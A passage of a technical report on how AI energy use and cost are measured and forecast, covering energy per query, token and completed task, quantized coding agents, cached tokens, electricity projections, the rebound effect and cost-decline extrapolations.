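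Estimates also disagree because some report the median query and others the mean. The Microsoft team estimated that a billion queries a day would take 0.7 gigawatt-hours, or 0.7 Wh each, which is more than twice their median. A factor of 1.31 accounts for spare machines, networking and demand that varies over the day. The remaining factor of about 1.7 is the ratio of the mean to the median. If a tenth of the queries were long, the mean would rise to 1.7 Wh, but the median would hardly change.

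**Batch size.** Larger batches share each reading of the model's parameters among more users. Chung, Wu and colleagues found that this can cut energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5. The AI Energy Score benchmark uses a batch of one to make models easier to compare. It measured 1.72 Wh per query for Llama 3.1 70B, whereas a test under more realistic conditions measured 0.08 Wh with the same number format. Different reply lengths may explain some of that twentyfold gap, but batching probably explains most of it.

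OpenAI has not disclosed how many parameters GPT-4o has, so outside estimates rely on guesses about its size. Epoch AI's best guess was 200 billion in total, but it used the upper end of its range, 400 billion, and assumed that a quarter were active. With 200 billion, the same calculation gives 0.15 Wh. Jegham and colleagues guessed that GPT-4o runs on all eight chips of a server. If it needed only four, their estimate would fall by nearly half.

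### Energy per response or per token

ML.ENERGY, a University of Michigan project that maintains a public leaderboard of energy measurements, mainly reports energy per response rather than per token. Chung, Liu and colleagues explain that part of a reply isn't a completed request, and that energy per token doesn't reflect how much text a model writes. Given the same prompts, Mistral Large's replies were on average 36% longer than those of Mixtral 8×7B. If two such models used the same energy per token, the one with longer replies would use 36% more energy per response on average.

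A busy server works on many requests at once, so ML.ENERGY can't meter one reply separately. It waits until the server is handling as many requests as its settings allow and then calculates

energy per response = (energy used in that period ÷ tokens generated in it) × average tokens per response

The result describes a well-used server. A service with quiet hours would use more energy per reply.

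Comparing ordinary chat with a reasoning task shows how much the choice of unit matters. Chung, Wu and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B on ordinary chat and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, with reasoning switched on only for the latter.

| Qwen 3 32B on one B200 chip | Chat | Reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per response | 627 | 7,035 | 11 |
| Energy per token | 0.151 J | 0.312 J | 2.1 |
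| Energy per response | 95 J | 2,192 J | 23 |

The energy per token doubles because long replies take up more memory, which leaves room for only 128 simultaneous requests instead of 512. Multiplying the energy per token in chat by the length of a reasoning reply would therefore give 1,062 joules, less than half the true figure.

*Position* (2026), which treats data centres as factories that turn electricity into tokens, proposes energy per token as the main measure of efficiency. For models with about 65 billion parameters, it uses a reference value of 3 to 4 joules per token, with large variation between systems. That is more than 20 times what Qwen 3 32B used per token in chat, although those models are only about twice as large, so estimates still disagree after dividing by tokens. Uptime Institute's *The problem with energy per token* (2026) points out that the same cluster can produce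 very different amounts of output depending on how its operators configure and use it.

### Two estimates on a common basis

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case because its size is public. Jegham and colleagues estimate that a 300-token reply uses 1.99 Wh. ML.ENERGY measured 0.21 Wh, according to the comparison by Oviedo and colleagues. The estimate is 9.5 times the measurement.

ML.ENERGY's replies averaged 367 tokens. Scaling them to 300 gives

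0.21 × 300 ÷ 367 = 0.17 Wh

That figure covers only the chips, while Jegham and colleagues include the rest of the server and the building but no idle machines. In Google's data, host processors and memory add 43% to the chips' energy (0.06 ÷ 0.14). Jegham and colleagues add 14% for the building, so the measurement becomes

0.17 × 1.43 × 1.14 = 0.28 Wh

The two estimates still differ by a factor of about 7 after both corrections, which partly offset each other. Adjusting for the longer replies lowers ML.ENERGY's figure slightly, and adjusting for the narrow boundary raises it.

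Batch size could account for most of the remaining factor of 7. Jegham and colleagues assume a batch of eight, and in their test on GPT-4o, each doubling of the batch size between 4 and 16 cut the energy per query by about 44%. If further doublings saved as much, a batch of roughly 80 would remove the difference. The savings shrink as batches grow, so the batch would have to be larger than that, but ML.ENERGY's tests use batches of several hundred where memory allows.

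A third estimate, from Oviedo and colleagues, supports the lower figure. They also assume full servers and estimate that the same model uses 0.39 Wh for a typical reply of 300 tokens, only 1.4 times the converted measurement. Estimates that assume busy servers therefore agree fairly well once they cover the same equipment and the same length of reply. It is harder to establish how busy commercial servers are, because Altman, Google and Mistral did not disclose batch sizes.

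## Does energy saved per token remain saved per completed task?

Energy saved per token can be lost if the model needs more tokens or more attempts to finish a task. Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, tested this by running the same agents at two levels of numerical precision. The lower precision used 6% to 16% less energy per token on average. In each of the three main experiments, it clearly used more energy per completed task on only three tasks. Across all tasks, however, results varied too much between runs to show an average saving per completed task.

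### The same model in fewer bits

Quantization means storing a model's weights in fewer bits. The 16-bit version of the study's main model takes up 57 GiB. The 4-bit version takes up about 30% of that, rather than 25%, because it also stores shared scaling values and keeps some weights at 6 bits. The smaller file saves energy because the chip reads less data for each token, but rounding the weights may cause the model to make more mistakes.

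Abkin and colleagues compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of two open models. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token. Devstral Small 2 is a dense model with 24 billion parameters. Each machine had one Nvidia A100 graphics card and two AMD processors and handled one request at a time. The researchers read the energy counters of the graphics card and processors every tenth of a second. These counters don't cover memory, fans or losses in the power supply, and the main results also exclude the energy used to load the model.

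The agents attempted 29 tasks, each with an automatic check that they couldn't see. The tasks included querying a sales database, cleaning event records, writing fast functions and finding defects the researchers had planted in a Python library. Qwen attempted all the tasks under tight limits on the number of rounds and the length of the history, then again under generous limits. Devstral attempted them only under the generous limits. The comparisons use six or ten attempts per task at each precision.

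### How the saving disappears

The researchers divided the energy of all attempts, including failed ones, by the number of successes. Comparing 4-bit with 8-bit then gives

ratio of energy per completed task = per-token ratio × token factor × boundary factor

The per-token ratio compares the energy that model calls use per output token. The token factor compares the output tokens needed per completed task. The boundary factor compares how much tools and waiting add to the energy of the model calls.

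In one task, the agent had to report the number of transactions and the net amount for every customer segment in a database of a million rows. The 4-bit Qwen model used 14% less energy per token but needed 59% more tokens per completion, and the boundary factor was 0.94:

0.86 × 1.59 × 0.94 = 1.29

A completed task therefore used about 29% more energy at 4 bits. Energy for the model calls rose 37%, but energy for tools and waiting rose less, which is why the boundary factor is below 1. If we count only the model calls, a 14% saving per token can offset at most a 16% increase in tokens, since 1 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.16.

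Both versions solved this task in all ten attempts and ran the same database query. In six attempts, however, the 4-bit model left out a closing brace when submitting its answer, so the agent software rejected it and the model had to resubmit. In three other attempts, the 4-bit model described its plan before each step. Software that repaired a missing brace might remove much of the penalty, so this reversal depends partly on how strict the agent software is.

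### How often it happened

The table covers the tasks completed at least three times at each precision. The researchers randomly swapped the 4-bit and 8-bit labels on the recorded attempts to estimate how many conflicts to expect by chance.

| Experiment | Tasks compared | Cheaper precision differs per token and per task | Expected by chance | Clear reversals | Average energy per completed task, 4-bit against 8-bit |
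|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, tight limits | 23 | 10 | 8.6 | 3 | +17% |
| Qwen, generous limits | 21 | 10 | 8.2 | 3 | −8% |
| Devstral, generous limits | 26 | 8 | 4.8 | 3 | −8% |

Chance could explain most of the conflicts, but probably not the clear reversals, since at most 3% of the random swaps produced three or more of them. The same three Qwen tasks reversed under both sets of limits and on different machines, so the nine reversals come from six combinations of model and task.

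None of the averages in the last column differs clearly from zero. Tokens per completed task varied far more than energy per token, and that variation can easily hide a saving of 6% to 16%. Someone who chose 4-bit based on a per-token benchmark would usually not be making a mistake, but couldn't count on their electricity bill falling by 6% to 16%.

On the tasks that clearly reversed, 4-bit used a median of 66% more energy per completed task. The largest increase was on the customer-segment task with a smaller database, where 4-bit used 3.5 times as much energy because it took eight rounds instead of three. These increases are probably overestimates, because the researchers selected tasks with large differences and then measured the differences on the same runs. When they selected tasks using half of the runs and measured the increase on the other half, the median for Qwen was 31% with tight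 limits and 45% with generous ones. For Devstral, the choice based on energy per task held up in only two of five such checks, so luck may explain some of its reversals.

Most of the extra energy went into extra tokens. On the database tasks with tight limits, the 4-bit Qwen model submitted a wrong answer in 20 of 60 attempts, compared with 6 for the 8-bit version. Its tool calls were missing or malformed 27 times, versus 3 at 8 bits. Devstral at 4 bits solved one software repair every time but took about 70% more rounds, partly because it reran tests that had already passed.

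On the software repairs, how the 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen compared depended on the limits. With tight limits, each version succeeded in 28 of about 90 attempts. When the researchers repeated the repairs with generous limits, the 4-bit version succeeded 45 times and the 8-bit version 26 times. One repair task accounts for nearly half of that gap, so the gap is weak evidence that the 4-bit version was better at the repairs.

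### Intelligence per watt

A larger energy saving can outweigh more mistakes. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested quantization on single questions, which the model answered once without tools. On a set of graduate-level questions, storing Qwen3-14B in 4 bits instead of 16 cut its energy use by a factor of 3.2 and its accuracy from 54.5% to 49.0%. Energy per correct answer therefore fell by a factor of 2.9, so most of the saving remained.

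Their main measure relates accuracy to power:

intelligence per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power during a question

Accuracy per watt falls between a token measure and a task measure because it counts correct answers but not completed jobs. For the best model that people could run on their own hardware, it rose 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025, or about 2.3× a year. Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 71.3%, a factor of 3.1, and lower power use contributed the remaining factor of 1.7. Perfect accuracy on the same questions would add only another factor of 1.4, so accuracy per watt can't keep rising at that rate without much faster progress on power.

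Dividing by watts also ignores how long an answer takes. On 80 command-line tasks, the model MiniMax-M2.5 was about as accurate on an Apple M4 Max (37.5%) as on eight H100s (39.7%). The Apple machine drew 295 watts and the H100s 1,151, so the Apple machine had 3.7 times as much intelligence per watt. But it took eleven times as long, so it used 17.5 kilojoules per correct answer, compared with 5.8 for the H100s. Accuracy per joule, which the paper also reports, is a better measure for anyone interested in electricity use. It rose 18-fold in 16 months, and faster chips contributed more to that rise than better models did.

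The headline figures come from about a million single-turn questions. For the chat questions, an answer counts as accurate if a judging model rates it at least as good as a larger model's answer. Agents face harder conditions, with long histories and tools that can fail. GPT-OSS-120B scored 71.3% on the single-turn questions but 28.2% on the command-line tasks on the same kind of Apple machine, and its intelligence per watt was a quarter as high. The measurements also cover only the chip that runs the model, processing one question at a time. On a data-centre chip, processing 64 questions together raised accuracy per joule by a factor of 11 to 20.

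### Comparing different models and agents

Energy use can differ far more between models and agent designs than between 4-bit and 8-bit versions of one model. Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Energy per Successful Goal*, measured the energy eight models used on 11,621 goals, such as word problems and factual questions. In one example, an agent failed twice before succeeding, using 487 joules over 21 model calls, or about 23 joules per call. Each failed attempt added about as much energy as a successful one but hardly changed the energy per call.

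The researchers then ranked models by energy per goal attempted and again by energy per success. In 6 of 14 rankings, the lowest-energy model changed from TinyLlama, with 1 billion parameters, to Qwen3 30B. TinyLlama used little energy per attempt but was often wrong. The result is less useful for choosing between models of similar ability, because their success rates are closer.

On goals that a single model call already solved fairly often, an agent used between 1.8 and 51 times as much energy per success. On exact calculations that a single call rarely got right, the agent, which could use a calculator, needed at most about a sixth as much. An agent that uses ten times as much energy per attempt can save energy per success only where a single call succeeds less than a tenth of the time.

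Web agents show the most extreme contrast between energy per token and total energy. In *Promoting Sustainable Web Agents*, Krupp, Geißler and colleagues (2025) ran five open agents on Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites. The table shows three of them on the same type of H100. Energy per token is total energy divided by the number of input tokens.

| Agent | Input tokens | Energy per token | Total energy | Steps correct |
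|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoWebGLM | 0.4 million | 3.0 J | 0.33 kWh | 53.5% |
| MindAct | 312 million | 0.014 J | 1.22 kWh | 43.5% |
| Synatra | 39 million | 0.31 J | 3.31 kWh | 15.9% |

AutoWebGLM used about 210 times as much energy per token as MindAct but only about a quarter as much in total, because it trims web pages before the model reads them. MindAct sends whole pages through a very small model, which uses little energy per token. Synatra used ten times as much energy as AutoWebGLM and got fewer than a third as many steps right, so it used roughly 34 times as much energy per correct step.

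Completing a task takes several correct steps, and the average Mind2Web task has 7.3. If each step succeeded independently 53.5% of the time, AutoWebGLM would finish only about 1% of such tasks without an error.

Krupp and colleagues also estimated MindAct's energy use from the length of the web pages and the energy per token. The estimate was 8.5 kWh, seven times what they had measured. They had assumed that the agent processes every page in full, but it stops early and reuses tokens.

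### What does a cached token use?

Outsiders can count the tokens a commercial agent uses but can't measure the energy its servers use. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of the 993 million tokens, 94.75% were cached tokens that the agent reread and 0.36% were output, a ratio of about 260 to 1. Nearly all the rest were new input that the provider stored for reuse.

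Cached tokens still use energy, because the model reads the stored results for its whole context back from memory for every output token. The number of these reads is roughly

output tokens × context length

A typical request in the engineer's log had 389 output tokens and a context of about 154,000 tokens, which comes to 60 million reads. The next table shows how much the log's estimated energy changes with the treatment of cached tokens. Its first row comes from EcoLogits, an open-source tool that estimates energy from output alone.

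| What the estimate charges for | Whole log | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Output only (EcoLogits) | 9.9 kWh | 0.71 Wh |
| Output and new input, cached tokens free | 36.8 kWh | 0.66 Wh |
| Also memory reads of cached tokens | 248 kWh | 11.5 Wh |
| Cached tokens as if they were new input | 456 kWh | 30.1 Wh |

The third row best describes what a server does, but its size is very uncertain. About 90% of it comes from memory reads. Vartziotis and colleagues took the energy per read from their earlier model, which they had compared with measurements only for requests with 500 input tokens. The total ranges from 105 to 585 kWh, depending on the guessed size of Anthropic's models. Using the energy that an H100 needs to stream data from memory could cut the total by a factor of 3.2. The researchers place their own figures at or towards the high end of the plausible range. The 25-fold gap between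 the first and third rows overstates the effect of caching. Assigning energy to cached tokens accounts for a factor of 6.7, and the rest comes mainly from different assumptions about the chips.

Even if the 248 kWh figure were exactly right, the energy per token would depend on which tokens we count. It is about 0.9 joules if we divide by all tokens and nearly 250 joules if we divide by output tokens alone.

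A change that saves energy overall can also raise the energy used per token. The researchers estimate that starting every task in a new session would have cut cached tokens by 76% and total energy from 248 to 97 kWh. Energy per token, counting all tokens, would have risen from 0.9 to about 1.3 joules, because most of the tokens removed were cached tokens, which use the least energy. The 61% saving is an upper limit, since an agent without its history might have to look things up again.

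Token logs can also give wrong totals. Claude Code repeats the same usage record for each part of a response, so adding up the records would have given 2.1 billion tokens instead of 993 million. For helper agents that the main agent starts, the main log includes only the last model call, which undercounts their tokens by a factor of ten.

### A measured coding agent

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the energy use of a coding agent on their own server. The agent ran a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on two Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task took about 2,989 kilojoules, or 0.83 kWh, which is nearly 3,500 times Google's figure for a median Gemini prompt. The paper doesn't give a success rate, so this is energy per attempt.

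The median attempt in the Texas A&M experiments used 2 to 7 kilojoules and lasted about half a minute or less. Most of the evidence on quantized agents therefore comes from jobs much shorter than these repairs, and longer jobs have more chances for an error to cause extra rounds.

During the coding work, the GPUs used 56% of the server's energy and the CPUs used 24%. Most of the rest went to fans and power conversion. While the agent ran tests and other tools, GPU power fell from about 800 watts to 150, but the CPUs kept working. Across coding, mathematics and ordinary chat, a meter on the GPUs alone would have missed 41% to 45% of the energy. Because that share was so similar, GPU readings would still rank the three kinds of work correctly, but they would have to be multiplied by 1.7 to 1.8 to give the server's total energy. Those factors come from one server with unusually powerful CPUs,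 so other machines need their own.

The agent used 58.4 joules per output token, 63 times the 0.92 joules the same server used when it was busy with chat requests. Most of that gap comes from running requests one at a time, so that each reading of the model's parameters serves only one request. Mathematics problems run this way used 29.8 joules per token, 32 times the chat figure. The agent's longer context and its waits for tools roughly doubled that. A provider that runs many agents on one server could therefore avoid much of the gap, although long contexts limit how many agents fit in memory at once.

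## How far apart do forecasts drift when the denominator changes?

If a job first costs $50,000 to do with AI, its cost would fall to $500 in eight months at the fastest published rate of decline and in almost nine years at one of the slowest. The example comes from Epoch AI, which imagined that copying the web interface of a complex economic model would cost $50,000 when an AI could first do it. If the cost fell tenfold each year, the fast end of Epoch AI's rough range for a fixed capability, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

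For any annual factor, the wait is

years = log(starting cost ÷ target cost) ÷ log(annual factor)

The table keeps the $50,000 and the $500 and changes only the annual factor.

| Annual fall | What fell at that rate | Years until $500 | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68× | Cost of a SWE-bench Verified score, low end of the interval | Never | $108,000 |
| 1.49× | Cost of an arithmetic operation on new chips | 11.5 | $22,500 |
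| 1.7× | Cost of the lowest band of GPQA-Diamond scores | 8.7 | $17,300 |
| 4.7× | Cost of a SWE-bench Verified score, central estimate | 3.0 | $2,260 |
| 10× | Cost of a given capability, fast end of Epoch AI's range | 2.0 | $500 |
| 40× | Price per token at GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond | 1.25 | $31 |
| 900× | Price per token, fastest trend | 0.7 | 6 cents |

In the first row, the cost rises each year.

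The rates differ mainly because they measure different things. The 1.49× rate is for the price of arithmetic, regardless of what a model does with it. The 40× and 900× rates are for the price of tokens and don't account for how many a job takes. The range of waiting times therefore shows the effect of choosing a measure. It isn't a confidence interval, and an average of the rows would be meaningless. Even the right measure leaves a lot of uncertainty. The SWE-bench estimate has an interval of 0.68× to 32× a year, which by itself gives waits from 1.3 years to never.

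Copying an interface is work for an agent, so the software repairs in SWE-bench are the closest match. Three years is probably the best single guess, but it is weak because the repairs are much smaller jobs and the estimate rests on little data. The token rates would apply only if the number of tokens per completed job stayed the same.

Costs that don't fall can delay the date further. Suppose the $50,000 covers only computation, and a person paid $60 an hour needs eight hours to check the result. The check costs $480, so the cost of computation has to fall to $20 before the total reaches $500. If that cost falls 10× a year, this takes 3.4 years instead of two. At 4.7× a year, it takes about five years instead of three.

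A buyer may not need to wait for the price to fall to $500. If a software firm would charge $20,000 for the same interface, AI becomes cheaper after a 2.5-fold fall in its price, which takes five months at 10× a year, seven months at 4.7× and 21 months at 1.7×. The longest wait is still more than four times the shortest, but the difference is now only about 16 months.

### Matching the measure to the question

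| Question | What to extrapolate | What else the forecast needs |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI do an existing job cheaply? | Fixed-capability cost per completed task | The price of human work and of checking |
| When will a new capability become affordable? | The date it first becomes possible, then its fixed-capability cost | Its starting cost |
| How much will firms spend? | Average cost per task | The number of tasks and the mix of models |
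| How much electricity will AI use? | Energy per task, or power per server | The number of tasks, or of servers |

A trend in time horizons gives the date when some agent can first do a job, but not the date when most people can afford to use one for it. Epoch AI made a related criticism of Ord's work on hourly agent costs, saying that he compared only models that were the best available at release and so left out how much cheaper the same ability later becomes.

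The starting cost may also rise from one capability to the next. If a harder job than Epoch AI's becomes possible a year later, and starting costs rise as fast as the record costs that Gundlach and colleagues measured (3–18× a year), the job will cost $150,000 to $900,000 at first. If that cost then fell 10× a year, it would take 2.5 to 3.3 years to reach $500. A forecaster who assumed the same two-year wait for every new capability would predict the $500 price six to fifteen months too early. These estimates are rough because the 3–18× range comes from very few models.

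### Token demand and the capacity to serve it

Forecasts of total spending or electricity need a second number:

total = number of tasks × resource per task

If the cost per task falls tenfold and the number of tasks grows twentyfold, total spending doubles. An efficiency trend covers only the change in cost per task, so a forecast of total spending also needs an estimate of how many tasks will be run.

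In May 2026, Epoch AI compared growth in token demand with growth in the capacity to serve it. The number of tokens Google processed had grown about 10× in a year, as had an outside estimate for all providers. Capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4× a year. Epoch AI estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second by assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily, perhaps 14 million people, would match the heavy use reported at Apple and Meta.

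At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity grows by a factor of 2.9 a year. The world's Blackwell chips could serve about 6 billion output tokens a second at the end of 2025 if each request had 25,000 input tokens. Demand would exceed capacity in about five months under the high estimate and about three years under the low one. With 128,000 input tokens per request, capacity is only 500 million output tokens a second, and the high estimate of demand is already eight times that.

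Providers can't process more tokens than they have capacity for, so if they handled ten times as many with 3.4 times the capacity, the remaining factor of 2.9 must have come from smaller models, shorter or cached requests, or chips that had been idle. Epoch AI suspects that more efficient models enabled much of the growth. If efficiency keeps contributing the same factor each year, total token use can keep growing 10× a year without a shortage. The predicted "compute crunch" applies to large models, whose tokens would become more expensive while everyday users moved to smaller ones.

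Spending can also grow far faster than any published price falls. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. OpenAI's chart for the median researcher, as Willison describes it, rises from almost nothing in February to about $50 a day in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August. Another year of monthly doubling would bring the $600 to about $2.5 million a day per researcher, so this growth has to slow soon.

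The number of users is also growing quickly. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of individual, non-developer users of Codex, its coding agent, had risen 137-fold since August 2025. Within OpenAI, where adoption started earlier, the number had risen 12-fold. Growth from a small base is a weak guide to the next year, but a forecast based only on the cost per task would have left out all of this growth.

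### Two electricity projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the best-known global projection. In the base case of the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), data centres use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. For the United States alone, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects 649 TWh. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory prepares these US estimates with support from the US Department of Energy.

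Both projections multiply the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship by the power each one draws, rather than starting from tasks or tokens.

| | IEA | Berkeley Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Area | World | United States |
| Recent use | 485 TWh (2025) | 192 TWh (2024) |
| Use in 2030 | 950 TWh | 649 TWh (range 521–843) |
| AI chips shipped per year | 2.2 times as many in 2030 as in 2025 | 2.7 times as many in 2030 as in 2024 |
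| What the other scenarios change | AI adoption, supply bottlenecks, efficiency | Shipments, server lifetime, idle power, utilisation |

The IEA and Berkeley Lab forecasts are hard to reconcile. The IEA's base case adds 535 TWh by 2030 to its estimate of 415 TWh for world use in 2024. Berkeley Lab's central case adds 457 TWh in the United States alone, which is 85% of the IEA's worldwide growth. One possible reason is that Berkeley Lab has only worldwide shipment figures for custom AI chips, such as Google's, and assigns all of those chips to the United States. The IEA used a similar method for its 2025 projection for the country, which was about 430 TWh. Smith and colleagues think the gap shows how sensitive such forecasts are to assumed shipments.

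Berkeley Lab's other assumptions matter too. In its central case, servers that run AI models (rather than train them) are busy only 20% of the time in 2030, and an idle server draws 20% of its rated power. If a busy server draws its full rated power, the average is

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 20% = 36% of rated power

and idle time accounts for nearly half of the electricity. Doubling the work would raise the average to 52%, so the server would use only 44% more electricity for twice as many answers. Energy per answer then depends on how much demand there is, and a forecaster can't simply multiply today's figure by tomorrow's traffic. Raising both the idle power and the busy share to 30% adds 133 TWh to the national total, the largest effect of any single scenario.

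Shortening the life of AI servers from five years to four lowers the total by 9%. The model keeps shipments constant, with no extra shipments to replace servers that wear out sooner, so fewer servers are running at any time.

Even a count of chips is an unstable denominator. Analysts recently cut their forecasts of 2030 chip shipments by as much as half but raised their revenue forecasts, because manufacturers now sell fewer chips that are more powerful and more expensive. Anyone who multiplied the new chip count by the power of an old chip would have predicted a large fall in electricity use.

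AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and five more years at that rate would multiply their use by 7.6. Extrapolating from chip sales gives a higher figure. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5× a year. If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, the electrical power those chips need grows about 1.8× a year, or 18-fold in five years. The IEA projects that AI-focused data centres' use will only triple by 2030, because memory, transformers, gas turbines and grid connections are in short supply. It cites estimates that memory production can support up to about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year until the end of 2027. Those limits make the 18-fold figure implausible for 2030, though the IEA says use could exceed its projection in the 2030s.

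Past projections have been too low. Berkeley Lab's 2016 report did not predict the growth of AI servers, and by 2018 electricity use was above all its scenarios, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. The 2030 range in *Powering Intelligence 2026*, from the US electricity research institute EPRI, is 60% higher than in EPRI's earlier scenarios.

### The rebound effect

When a service becomes cheaper, people use more of it, which cancels part of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If the extra use more than cancels the saving, they call it the Jevons paradox, after the economist who described it for coal in the nineteenth century.

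The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of demand, *ε*, which measures how strongly use responds to cost. If the cost per task falls by a factor *f*, then

number of tasks grows by *f*^*ε*, and the total changes by *f*^(*ε* − 1)

If the cost per task falls tenfold, an elasticity of 0.5 means people do 3.2 times as many tasks and spend 68% less in total. With an elasticity of 1.2, they do 16 times as many and spend 58% more. The same calculation works for energy if the cost per task changes in proportion to the energy per task.

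For AI, nobody seems to have a good estimate of *ε*. The IEA cites the Jevons paradox to explain why total electricity use will keep rising, but gives no elasticity. It reports that the major providers' active users tripled in a year and their revenue grew fivefold, while energy per task had been falling by at least a factor of 10 a year. This is consistent with a strong rebound, but the models also improved over the same year, and people may have used them more for that reason.

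Spending by OpenAI's researchers suggests that a model's ability can affect use more than its price. Willison's best guess is that the jump from about $150 to $600 a day came when they got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Its tokens cost more than its predecessor's, so if he is right, use grew without any fall in the token price. The researchers don't pay the bill, so they are a poor guide to ordinary customers. A cleaner test of the effect of price would track use of one unchanged model after a price cut, excluding use by customers who switched from rivals.

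When chips are scarce, the rebound in use could cancel almost all the electricity savings from greater efficiency. If every server is busy and customers are waiting, a model that needs half the energy per token lets the provider serve twice as many tokens with the same electricity. The shipment-based projections come close to assuming this, because in them more efficient software changes neither the number of servers nor the power they draw. The IEA's High Efficiency Case is an exception because it keeps demand for AI services the same as in the base case, so better models and software reduce the electricity needed.

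New kinds of work also complicate forecasts. If energy per task kept falling tenfold a year until 2030 while AI-focused data centres tripled their electricity use, those centres could do 300,000 times as many tasks of today's kind. People would not need that many chatbot replies. Kauf (2026), in the IEA slides *Key questions on energy and AI*, notes that data centres already use enough electricity to generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. She concludes that the projected growth depends on new uses such as agents.

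The IEA estimates that one open model uses 0.05 watt-hours of chip energy for a simple text reply and 50 watt-hours for an agent task with reasoning. A billion replies a day would use about 0.02 TWh a year, while a billion agent tasks a day would use about 18 TWh. The agent figure is uncertain. The IEA scaled it up from single replies by assuming four to six calls to the model, and the coding agent that Luo and colleagues measured used about nine times the IEA's figure per attempt. A forecast of AI's electricity use therefore depends far more on how many long agent tasks people will run than on the energy of a chatbot reply.

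### Will cheaper models catch up?

Whether developers with small budgets catch up with the leaders depends on the scale used to measure performance, according to Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They compare a developer that spends the same amount on training every year with one whose spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The first developer's effective computation (the amount of computation, adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a factor *a* each year and the second's by a larger factor *b*. If both start at *C*₀ and *P* is the performance that a given amount of computation buys, the gap after *t* years is

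*P*(*b*^*t* *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* *C*₀)

Fogelson and colleagues call a metric "meek" if this gap shrinks to zero in the long run and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any metric with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. For unlimited metrics that grow smoothly enough, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log *C*. The logarithms of the two amounts of computation are *t* log *b* + log *C*₀ and *t* log *a* + log *C*₀, and their ratio approaches log *b* ÷ log *a*. Taking the logarithm again turns this ratio into a difference, so if performance grows as log log *C*, the gap approaches a nonzero constant.

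One metric can have an upper limit while a closely related one does not. Suppose a task consists of independent steps, and a model has a small probability of failing each step. Its success rate on a ten-step task can't exceed 100%, but the number of steps it can complete half the time has no limit. The error rates below are invented.

| | Error per step | Success on ten steps | Steps completed half the time |
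|---|---|---|---|
| Now, cheap model | 1% | 90.4% | 69 |
| Now, leading model | 0.5% | 95.1% | 138 |
| Later, cheap model | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 |
| Later, leading model | 0.01% | 99.9% | 6,931 |

The gap on ten-step tasks shrinks from 4.7 percentage points to 0.9, even as the leading model goes from completing tasks twice as long as the other model can to completing tasks ten times as long. An engineer who gives an agent short tasks and checks each result would soon see little reason to pay for the leading model, but one who wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible would see more reason every year.

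The gap in a meek metric first widens and then narrows, but the theorem gives no dates, and the narrowing may take a long time. The theorem also assumes that everyone gets the same improvements in algorithms. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that leading companies may keep some improvements secret, which would slow the others down, though cheap models would still eventually catch up on meek metrics as long as some shared progress continued. If only the best model is rewarded, even a tiny lead is enough to win.

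Leaderboard data already show some convergence. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that models in 2026 are closer to the top of the Arena leaderboard than models in 2025 were. Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and ratings of this kind have no fixed upper limit, so the convergence isn't simply caused by scores crowding towards 100%. But voters may be unable to tell two good answers apart, and the ratings would then converge even if the models' abilities on hard, long tasks didn't.

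Epoch AI expects any capability of the leading models to be widely available in less than a year. Even if that holds for every fixed level of ability, the leading models' advantage in task length can keep growing, because they will have improved further by the time cheap models reach that level.

### What breaks an extrapolation

Most of these trends cover less time than the forecasts based on them. Gundlach and colleagues' data cover 19 months, and the 1.7× rate would have to hold for more than five times that long to bring the $50,000 job down to $500. The 900× rate would need to hold for eight months, but it is based on only seven months of data.

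The sample can also change during the measurement period. When a cheap host stops offering an old model, the lowest listed price rises even though the technology hasn't got worse. Gundlach and colleagues removed such increases, which makes sense for measuring efficiency but hides a price rise from anyone who still needs the old model. They also had no price history for cached tokens, which make up a large part of the cost of SWE-bench, so they used current prices throughout. The 4.7× therefore leaves out any earlier fall in cached-token prices.

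More frequent releases can look like faster progress. If a company releases one model a year, the best model on sale is six months old on average, compared with about two weeks if it releases one a month. A chart that carries each record forward until the next would show a burst of progress when the company switched from yearly to monthly releases, even if its research moved at a constant speed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* checks for this by drawing a straight line between records, and by testing three other ways of choosing the data. Its main conclusions held under all four.

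Epoch AI thinks there is probably a limit to how far developers can shrink a model and still have a capable general agent, however they train it. Suppose that limit is 3 billion parameters and the first model to do the $50,000 job uses 100 billion per token. Shrinking it could cut the arithmetic 33-fold. The remaining factor of three would have to come from elsewhere, and would take almost three more years if only the price of arithmetic kept falling, at 1.49× a year.

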